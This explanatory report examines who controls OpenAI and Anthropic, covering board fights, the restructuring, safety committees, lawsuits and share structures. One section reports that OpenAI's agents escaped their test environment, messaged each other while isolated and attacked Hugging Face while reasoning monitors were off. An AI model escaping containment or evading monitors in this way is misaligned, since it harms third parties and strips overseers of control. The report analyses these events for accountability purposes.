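For this reason, Kwon and colleagues want the same restrictions to apply to executives. A laboratory could also have an independent security officer approve access to unreleased models and report unusual requests to the board. The officer should also approve access to models without the usual safety training, because these follow requests that a public model would refuse. Monitoring software needs separate protection, since an insider who can alter the model may also be able to alter the software that monitors it. Kwon and colleagues therefore advise governments to get their testing tools from outside the company they are testing, and to buy AI from more than one supplier.

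### What the published rules say about the companies themselves

Published behaviour rules give outsiders a standard for judging a model. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude must never help a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. It should also refuse to help with less drastic attempts to concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the person is using a fair process, remains answerable to courts, elections or a free press, and acts openly. The reasoning resembles that of Davidson and colleagues, because the constitution compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped people from seizing power.

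OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says that humanity should control how AI is used. In it, OpenAI promises not to let its models be used for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. The Model Spec also bars the models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself, which covers a more ordinary abuse of the company's position. But it ranks OpenAI's own rules above all other instructions, and it relies more on the company keeping its promises than on the model refusing the company. Anthropic's rule is better designed for cases where the company's leaders are the problem.

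Neither document can restrain someone who secretly retrains the model to ignore it, and each company can rewrite its own rules. A critic writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can also change its main safety policy at any time, and that everything therefore rests on trust.

Outsiders can check part of this by giving a public model test requests and comparing its answers with the published rules, but they can't test a model that only staff use. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic's published plan for future safety work, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, leaves out some details to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. Those are fair reasons to withhold the details from the public, but not from an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who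 works inside the company.

Anthropic has promised to report on internal models that pose notable new risks, including any much more capable model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The report can come a reasonable period after deployment. The officer in charge of Anthropic's scaling policy can let staff start using a new internal model temporarily before the audit is complete, and usually will. During that time, a few people have a more capable system than anyone outside the company, and the auditors have not finished checking it for hidden loyalties.

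## Does OpenAI's nonprofit control its company in practice?

OpenAI is the best-documented test of whether a charity can control an AI company, because its directors fired the chief executive and reinstated him five days later.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money than donors would give. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, which governed the subsidiary. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private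 Gain, a campaign by two advocacy groups, the nonprofit also reserved the right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board consisted of Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

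By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, who was himself a director, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees were about to sell shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. Investors lobbied for his return, and some considered suing. On the night of 21 November the directors agreed to reinstate him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman returned to the board the following March.

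The directors could dismiss Altman, and no court reversed their decision, but the company's value lay mostly in staff who could resign and in Microsoft's money and computing power. Microsoft's licence would have let it continue the work with OpenAI's former employees. If the directors had refused to reinstate him, the nonprofit might soon have controlled a company with almost no researchers. Toner reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. But the public would have gained little if the same people had built the same models at Microsoft.

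The directors also made mistakes that a better-prepared board could avoid. They had no permanent successor ready, and their interim chief executive, Mira Murati, soon sided with Altman. They gave no examples of his lack of candour, so employees couldn't judge whether it justified the dismissal. A board with a clear public case and some support among senior staff might therefore have won.

The people involved still disagree about the reasons. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. She said, for example, that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit about a 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other.

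OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the previous directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, finances or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The dispute is about whether the directors had good reason to stop trusting Altman. Trust and safety are also harder to separate than the summary suggests, because part-time directors learn about a model's risks largely from the chief executive.

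### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the nonprofit would do charitable work in health care, education and science. Investors influenced the timing, because OpenAI had to finish the change by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round, according to TechRider.ro's *Procurorul general din California refuză să se alăture procesului intentat de Musk*.

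The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In May 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and on 28 October it completed a revised restructuring. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded the conditions for the restructuring in a memorandum with the company. The Delaware Department of Justice set out nearly the same conditions in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

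The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold 47%. The restructuring abolished the profit cap. In return, the Foundation got a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion, so its value would have to pass $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed, which might bias its decisions about releasing models.

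The Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares, which let it appoint all the company's directors and remove any of them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for any change to its mission, any sale of the company and most new shares that carry votes for directors. The memorandum calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole", but not its power to remove them, and shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to reach two thirds. The Foundation would then choose the replacement, so investors could remove a director for being too cautious but could not install their own candidate.

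The company's directors must balance the mission against profit on most questions, as at any PBC, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. Suppose they can release a model in March and earn $2 billion before a rival catches up, or wait until June while engineers fix a dangerous flaw. They cannot count the $2 billion for shareholders as a reason to choose March. A director could still argue that the money serves the mission by keeping OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals, so the rule limits which arguments directors can make but doesn't settle the decision.

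OpenAI hasn't said publicly what counts as a safety or security question. Not For Private Gain criticises the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. The rule does not cover executives' private donations, such as the $25 million from Brockman and his wife that Reuters described in *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees how the company develops and releases models. Under a contract between the Foundation and the company, the committee has an "effective approval right" over actions that affect safety and security. It can demand changes or stop a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not the company's, but other members may sit on both. Neither the contract nor the September 2024 board document that defines the committee's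 powers is public.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut to its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change. He would have to ask a court to stop it, because he has no veto.

All these duties refer to the mission, whose wording has changed. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's filings from different years and found that the mission statement no longer mentions safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofits at Tufts University, told the magazine that this will make it hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. The mission-only rule and the SSC partly address this concern because both explicitly cover safety. But a director who must consider only the mission can more easily favour an early release if the mission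 is to benefit humanity, with no mention of safety.

### Two boards with nine directors in common

The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation considered removing one of those nine from the company's board for neglecting safety, that director and the other eight would hold nine of the Foundation's 11 votes. If all nine recused themselves, the remaining two directors would decide.

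OpenAI says that the overlap between the two boards avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success together. This argument has some merit, because directors who know the business are harder to mislead and may find it easier to win over staff than the 2023 board did. But they are also less likely to act against a strategy they approved in their other role. The memorandum requires them to have yearly training on their separate duties to each board.

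Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the SSC, was at first the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The memorandum required a second such director within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they joined both boards, so neither counted. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation named Paul Christiano to its board only. California's text refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025, but even critics accept that Christiano's appointment meets the requirement.

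Christiano led OpenAI's research on AI alignment, or making systems do what people intend, until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He attends the company's board meetings without a vote and has joined the SSC. His appointment gives the committee a second member with deep technical knowledge and no duty to the company's shareholders.

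Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but others have business ties to it. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), and Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a software company that is an OpenAI partner. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* adds that D'Angelo, like Altman, owns part of OpenAI's supplier Cerebras. These ties don't prove that a director has put private interests first, but a test of independence based only on whether directors work for OpenAI would miss all of them.

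### What the safety committee has done

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He also said it had met no pushback.

Kolter's testimony was under oath, so it is better evidence than a company statement. But he did not say publicly which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what the company changed. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has only asked for delays they could easily accept. There is no public example of the SSC stopping something that Altman strongly wanted to do.

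The committee also appears to have few resources. Its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for them full time, though the company must give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to run its grant programmes, and still had no chief executive in September. Taylor told the court that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". That may fairly describe who does the daily work, but someone also has to check it, and a committee without staff must rely on reports from the people it supervises.

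OpenAI's written safety rules were also out of date. The company had not revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the risk thresholds for models, since April 2025. In the framework, OpenAI promised new safeguards before any model reached the "critical" level, but it rated its Astra model critical for hacking ability before publishing them. In August the company said it would update the framework. Until it does, the SSC has no published standard for judging whether the safeguards on such a model are good enough.

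The company must also publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards its mission. None had appeared by early September 2026, and there is no public sign of one since. The memorandum gives no date for the first report, but it was due in late October if the year began when the restructuring closed. A report could have explained how the SSC used its powers and what help it received.

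### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested this arrangement more severely than any release had. About two months earlier, OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had found a way out of their test environment, and by 12 May agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages.

On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed that weekend. The software that monitors the agents' reasoning wasn't running during these tests. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face announced the attack.

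It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes, or whether it took part in the decision to resume testing. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation. The incident also exposed a possible weakness in the committee's oversight, which covers development as well as release. The memorandum's clearest example of the committee's power is halting a release, but these models did their damage during internal tests. If the committee mainly reviews finished models, it would have had no reason to meet before the attack.

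### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and the company, about a year after he agreed not to oppose the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models. It also alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

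OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the company denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe. No court has ruled on the allegations. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK) notes that the 80 cases come from OpenAI's own reports and are not 80 confirmed attacks.

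Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, so the court could decide the case without considering whether the Foundation's directors did their duty. The complaint also treats the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI". The more the Foundation claims to control safety, the harder it will be for it to deny responsibility for the company's tests. If the Foundation has to pay part of a penalty, the money will come from a charity.

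Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, though California courts can also count each person who was misled. An order to monitor tests properly would probably matter much more than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side must hand over evidence. A settlement before trial might keep that evidence private.

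### Who can enforce the mission?

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves at his expense. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever and that Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, was trying to sabotage a competitor.

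On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment. The jury found that any harm to him had come before the cut-off dates, which were August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second.

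Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports an appeal there, but in a separate case in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or whether a donor like Musk may sue to enforce it. Donors usually can't, unless they attached conditions to their gifts. Musk had asked California's attorney general to join his suit, which would have avoided the question of his own right to sue, but the office declined in April 2025. It said he had not shown how the suit would benefit the public and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself. Two months earlier, he had led a $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI.

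In practice, this leaves the attorneys general as the only outsiders with a clear right to enforce the mission. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Other groups can only ask her or Bonta to act. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations urged Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI because of evidence from the trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

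California also depends on the industry it supervises. In the memorandum, OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that investment in AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's projected budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta's decision to sue is more significant because this dependence might make an attorney general hesitate.

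### Critics, defenders and a stock market listing

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, doubts that corporate structure makes much difference. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have very different legal forms but all resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, because they need so much capital. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

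Not For Private Gain reached a more mixed verdict. In September 2026 it checked 20 terms of the agreements and rated five as met, eight as presumably met, one as partly met and one as uncertain. Two were not yet due. It rated the other three as potentially breached: the mission-only rule, the duty to provide the Foundation with resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The eight presumed met include the SSC's approval right and the regular meetings with the attorneys general, so outsiders cannot check several of the terms that matter most.

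One argument for the arrangement is that it gives the nonprofit more control than OpenAI's 2024 proposal, which would have given it none. The Foundation appoints every director, its SSC has delayed models, and Christiano, who has long taken catastrophic risks from AI seriously, now helps oversee safety. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, although this hurt its competitive position. If so, the company can put safety before profit, at least after a public embarrassment. But it isn't clear whether the SSC or the managers decided on the pause, so it is weaker evidence that the Foundation controls the company.

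The restructuring also made the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world, with a stake worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. Two law professors testified at the trial that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, partly because it had created so much value for the nonprofit. But this wealth doesn't necessarily give the Foundation control over OpenAI, and having so much invested in one company gives the Foundation's directors a reason to protect that company's value.

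OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A listing would not by itself abolish the Class N shares. The Foundation would have to notify the attorneys general and then consent before the shares' rights could be cut. But nine of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board that would be seeking money from the listing, and OpenAI has not confirmed that the SSC's contractual rights would survive.

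Selling new shares would also make it easier for investors to remove directors. If the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 20%, the other shareholders could reach the two-thirds threshold with about 83% of their votes instead of 90%. Daily share prices would make the cost of a delay obvious to employees, who are paid partly in shares, as they were in 2023. But the disclosure rules for listed companies might make public the agreement that gives the SSC its power.

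## Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Two small groups share control of Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, which one foundation formally controls. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven founders, through a company they own together, cast 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder decisions. Neither group can simply give the other orders, so which one prevails depends on the decision.

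Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), it was the biggest public offering ever, and the company ended its first day worth $1.75 trillion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion. The investors who bought shares in the offering can't outvote either group.

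### The trust's original design

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain the trust's original rules, which they helped to draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law with five voting trustees. They must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic balances profit with its mission to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" and with the interests of the people its conduct affects. The company's directors have to strike the same balance. OpenAI's directors must ignore profit when safety is at stake, but this account describes no such duty for Anthropic's trustees.

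Anthropic chose the first trustees, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, so the others can drop a colleague quickly without having to prove misconduct. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". Morley and colleagues don't say what the trustees are paid. A trustee who relied on that pay would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if she owned no shares.

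The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need. The company can refuse to protect customers' secrets, or if the work would clearly cost more than it was worth. It must also give the trust advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The notice doesn't let the trustees veto an action, but it gives them time to persuade the directors they elected, or to replace them.

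### Seats left empty

Under the 2023 design, the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets. In December 2023 it still had one seat, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trust chose software executive Jay Kreps in May 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later.

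The trust was probably entitled to more directors than that. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, so the company had probably passed at least some of its fundraising targets. Yet the directors the trust chose remained a minority of the board until 2026. By then the board had seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, took the last of the four in April, but Kreps resigned in May and the trust had still not replaced him in October.

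The trust can lose its majority by leaving a seat empty. Suppose the directors are voting on whether to delay a model. The trust's three directors want to wait, and the other three, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, want to release it. Under the charter in force in October, Amodei breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so the model would be released. If the trust had filled its fourth seat with someone who also wanted to wait, the directors would have voted four to three for the delay.

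The trustees have also changed often. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was an early trustee. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, had joined, but he was not among the trustees Lichtenberg listed in October. Lichtenberg listed four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who had joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, who had joined in October. The fifth place was empty. People who have served for a few months are poorly placed to challenge founders who have run the company for five years.

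### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's common stock has five classes, according to the prospectus for the 2026 listing. In the table, "general votes" are votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
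| F | Founder LLC, the seven founders' company | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors, with generally no other vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other partners, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None unless the law requires one | Yes |

If Anthropic issued a billion new Class A shares, a founder with ordinary ten-vote shares would lose some influence, but the Class F share would still give Founder LLC exactly 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic told investors that the structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

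thezvi explains that employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $59 billion at $70 each. These shares carry no votes, so whoever manages the fund can't use them to help the founders win elections.

### How few people can decide?

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority directs the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore win every general vote, even if the other three and all the public shareholders disagree. If the founders don't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders.

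The number of founders needed for a majority could fall further, to two. The Class F share ends only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If three were left, any two who agreed could direct 50.1% of the votes at Anthropic.

The trust's voting rule is less clear. If it decides by simple majority, three of its five trustees can choose or remove all four Class T directors. A majority would still be three if only four trustees were serving, but two if only three were. Under a simple-majority rule, four founders and three trustees could together fill every seat on Anthropic's board.

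The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves. NDTV Profit explains that their power over him comes from electing directors. If they lost confidence in him, they would need four directors willing to vote him out, and might have to replace some who weren't. The founders can't use the Class F share to remove those four directors, because it carries no vote on them.

The board and the shareholders can also block each other on the largest decisions, because Delaware law normally requires both to approve a merger or a change to the charter. A board led by the trust's directors could refuse to propose a merger that the founders wanted, and four founders could vote down one that the board had approved. The directors have more control over ordinary business, because they can hire executives and set budgets without asking shareholders.

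That advantage depends on the directors making the decision. For *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked Kevin Frazier, director of the University of Texas's programme on AI law, who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier said he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus to leave that decision to the board. If managers can release a model without a board vote, the trust's majority may matter only after the release.

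### What the founders own

The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their financial stake. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering and kept roughly 240 million, or about 3.2% of Class A, according to Financial Express. Those shares give each founder another 1.6% of the general votes, which they can cast as they like. If all seven agree, they have about 61% in total.

The 3.2% figure overstates each founder's share of the company, because the Class N shares also have a claim on profits. NPR values each founder's stake at more than $20 billion, which is a little over 1% of $1.75 trillion. Together, the seven founders own roughly 8% or 9% of Anthropic.

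They have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would cut their combined stake to below 2% without reducing the Class F share's votes. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can keep a say in the Class F vote even after giving away 98% of their equity, though Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC. Founders can also sometimes keep the votes of shares they give away. Amodei holds irrevocable proxies to vote 4.6 million shares belonging to charitable funds.

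In Bebchuk and colleagues' model of minority controllers, founders who own 8% of a company would choose a project that gives them a private benefit worth 3% of its value, unless an alternative was worth at least about 35% more. The founders' pledge to give away most of their fortune makes this result harder to apply. They may care little about private profit, and would lose less by delaying a lucrative AI model. But the private benefit could also be the prestige of building the most capable model first, and because of the pledge they would bear even less of the financial cost of pursuing it.

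### Who can end each layer?

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the shareholders could agree to a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree to one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of shareholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers called a "failsafe". The required supermajority would rise over time, as the technology became more powerful.

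The rule appears to have changed by the time of the listing. NPR reports that ending the trust now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights. Other press reports give a threshold of 85% of shareholder votes, which doesn't match NPR's account and may refer to the older supermajority.

How easily the founders could overrule the trust depends on which votes count towards the majority. If the Class F share counted for its usual 50.1%, the founders' agreement would meet both conditions and the second would add nothing. But Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that the founders and employees could "basically ally" to neutralise the trustees, and thezvi also says the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' help. Both descriptions suggest the founders need other votes, and that the employees'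 Class E shares may count. If only Class A shares counted, the founders would start with about 22% and need the holders of more than another quarter of the class to join them.

The new rule protects the trust from investors better than the 2023 rule did, because they can't end it unless every founder agrees. A single founder who thinks the trustees are right can save it. But the trustees are most likely to clash with the founders, and the new rule gives the founders a veto over whether the trust survives. NPR doesn't explain what happens to the rule when one of the seven founders dies or leaves.

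As of October, the charter let the company convert the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders consented. If someone outside the trust obtained the share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, according to the Utah news site KSL.

The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust could outlast the founders' control. When the Class F share ends, so do the Class E shares, and ordinary shareholders gain the deciding votes on general matters. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. An investor who bought most of the Class A shares might need three annual elections to replace all the shareholder-elected directors, and would still face the trust's majority on the board.

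### How independent is the trust?

Frazier called choosing five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also pointed out that the founders had helped choose the first trustees. That could preserve the mission, because trustees who share it will try to protect it, or it could make them reluctant to oppose the people who picked them. Shah has been a trustee since the beginning. The others joined later, but everyone who chose them was either an original trustee or owed their place to the original trustees.

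Another weakness is that none of the four trustees serving in October was an AI safety researcher, although Anthropic wants trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. thezvi concludes that the LTBT "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The board has a safety and risk committee, but its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in the Trump White House. If the founders said that a model was safe, the trustees and the committee, as outsiders, would need independent technical advice to disagree with any confidence.

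Outsiders can't check how far the trust is free to act, because two of the most important documents were still secret shortly before the listing. In October, loops wrote that neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement was public. The trust seems to be a party to the voting agreement, which might oblige it to choose directors in a particular way. Some terms have since become public, but it isn't clear that the full text of either document has.

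Only the company and some of its shareholders have a clear right to make the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do their duty. Under the 2023 design, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They might sue a trustee for costing the company too much money, but they have less reason to sue one who is too timid in defending safety. No attorney general supervises the trust as a charity, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the OpenAI Foundation.

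Oddly, the independent trust's power also lets an executive help oversee Anthropic's governance. Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" if one holder elects most of its board, and doesn't require such a company to have an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee. She also chairs the board. The trust still chooses four directors itself, and Financial Express reports that the audit and pay committees are fully independent.

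Anthropic's best answer to these criticisms is that the trustees have no financial stake in the company. A trustee who votes for directors likely to delay a model doesn't lose money if the delay lowers the share price. But the description "financially disinterested" covers only the trustees, and the directors they elect do lose money when the price falls. Narasimhan holds about 176,000 shares, worth roughly $13 million at the middle of the planned price range, while Hastings and Liddell each hold fewer than 10,000. These holdings are tiny beside the founders' billions, and Narasimhan was already rich.

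Both special shares also protect Anthropic from hostile buyers. Amazon, a state fund or a rival laboratory could buy every Class A share on the market and still not elect most of the board. The prospectus lists this as a risk to investors, since it may prevent a takeover that would make them money. It is also one of the strongest arguments for the structure, because Anthropic fears that people who would misuse its models could gain control of them.

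### Could the trustees do too much?

Most critics worry that the trustees will be too weak. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry that people who answer to nobody could damage both the investors and the mission. They know of only three companies that have let investors be overridden by self-appointed guardians whose mission is sharply at odds with investors' interests: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

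Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, could protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's dismissal of Altman backfired in a similar way, because it nearly wiped out the investors and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors.

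Two failures are not much evidence, and Ben & Jerry's arrangement had worked quietly for two decades before it broke down. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, the argument explains why investors wanted the power to end Anthropic's trust, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Fortune (2026) reports that they consider Anthropic the better model of the two AI companies, though not because it has resolved the conflict between profit and mission. They accept that the switch makes the trustees less able to protect the public. But they were writing in May, about a switch controlled by an investor supermajority. A switch that also needs every founder's consent gives investors much less protection against the trustees.

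### One controller at Meta and SpaceX

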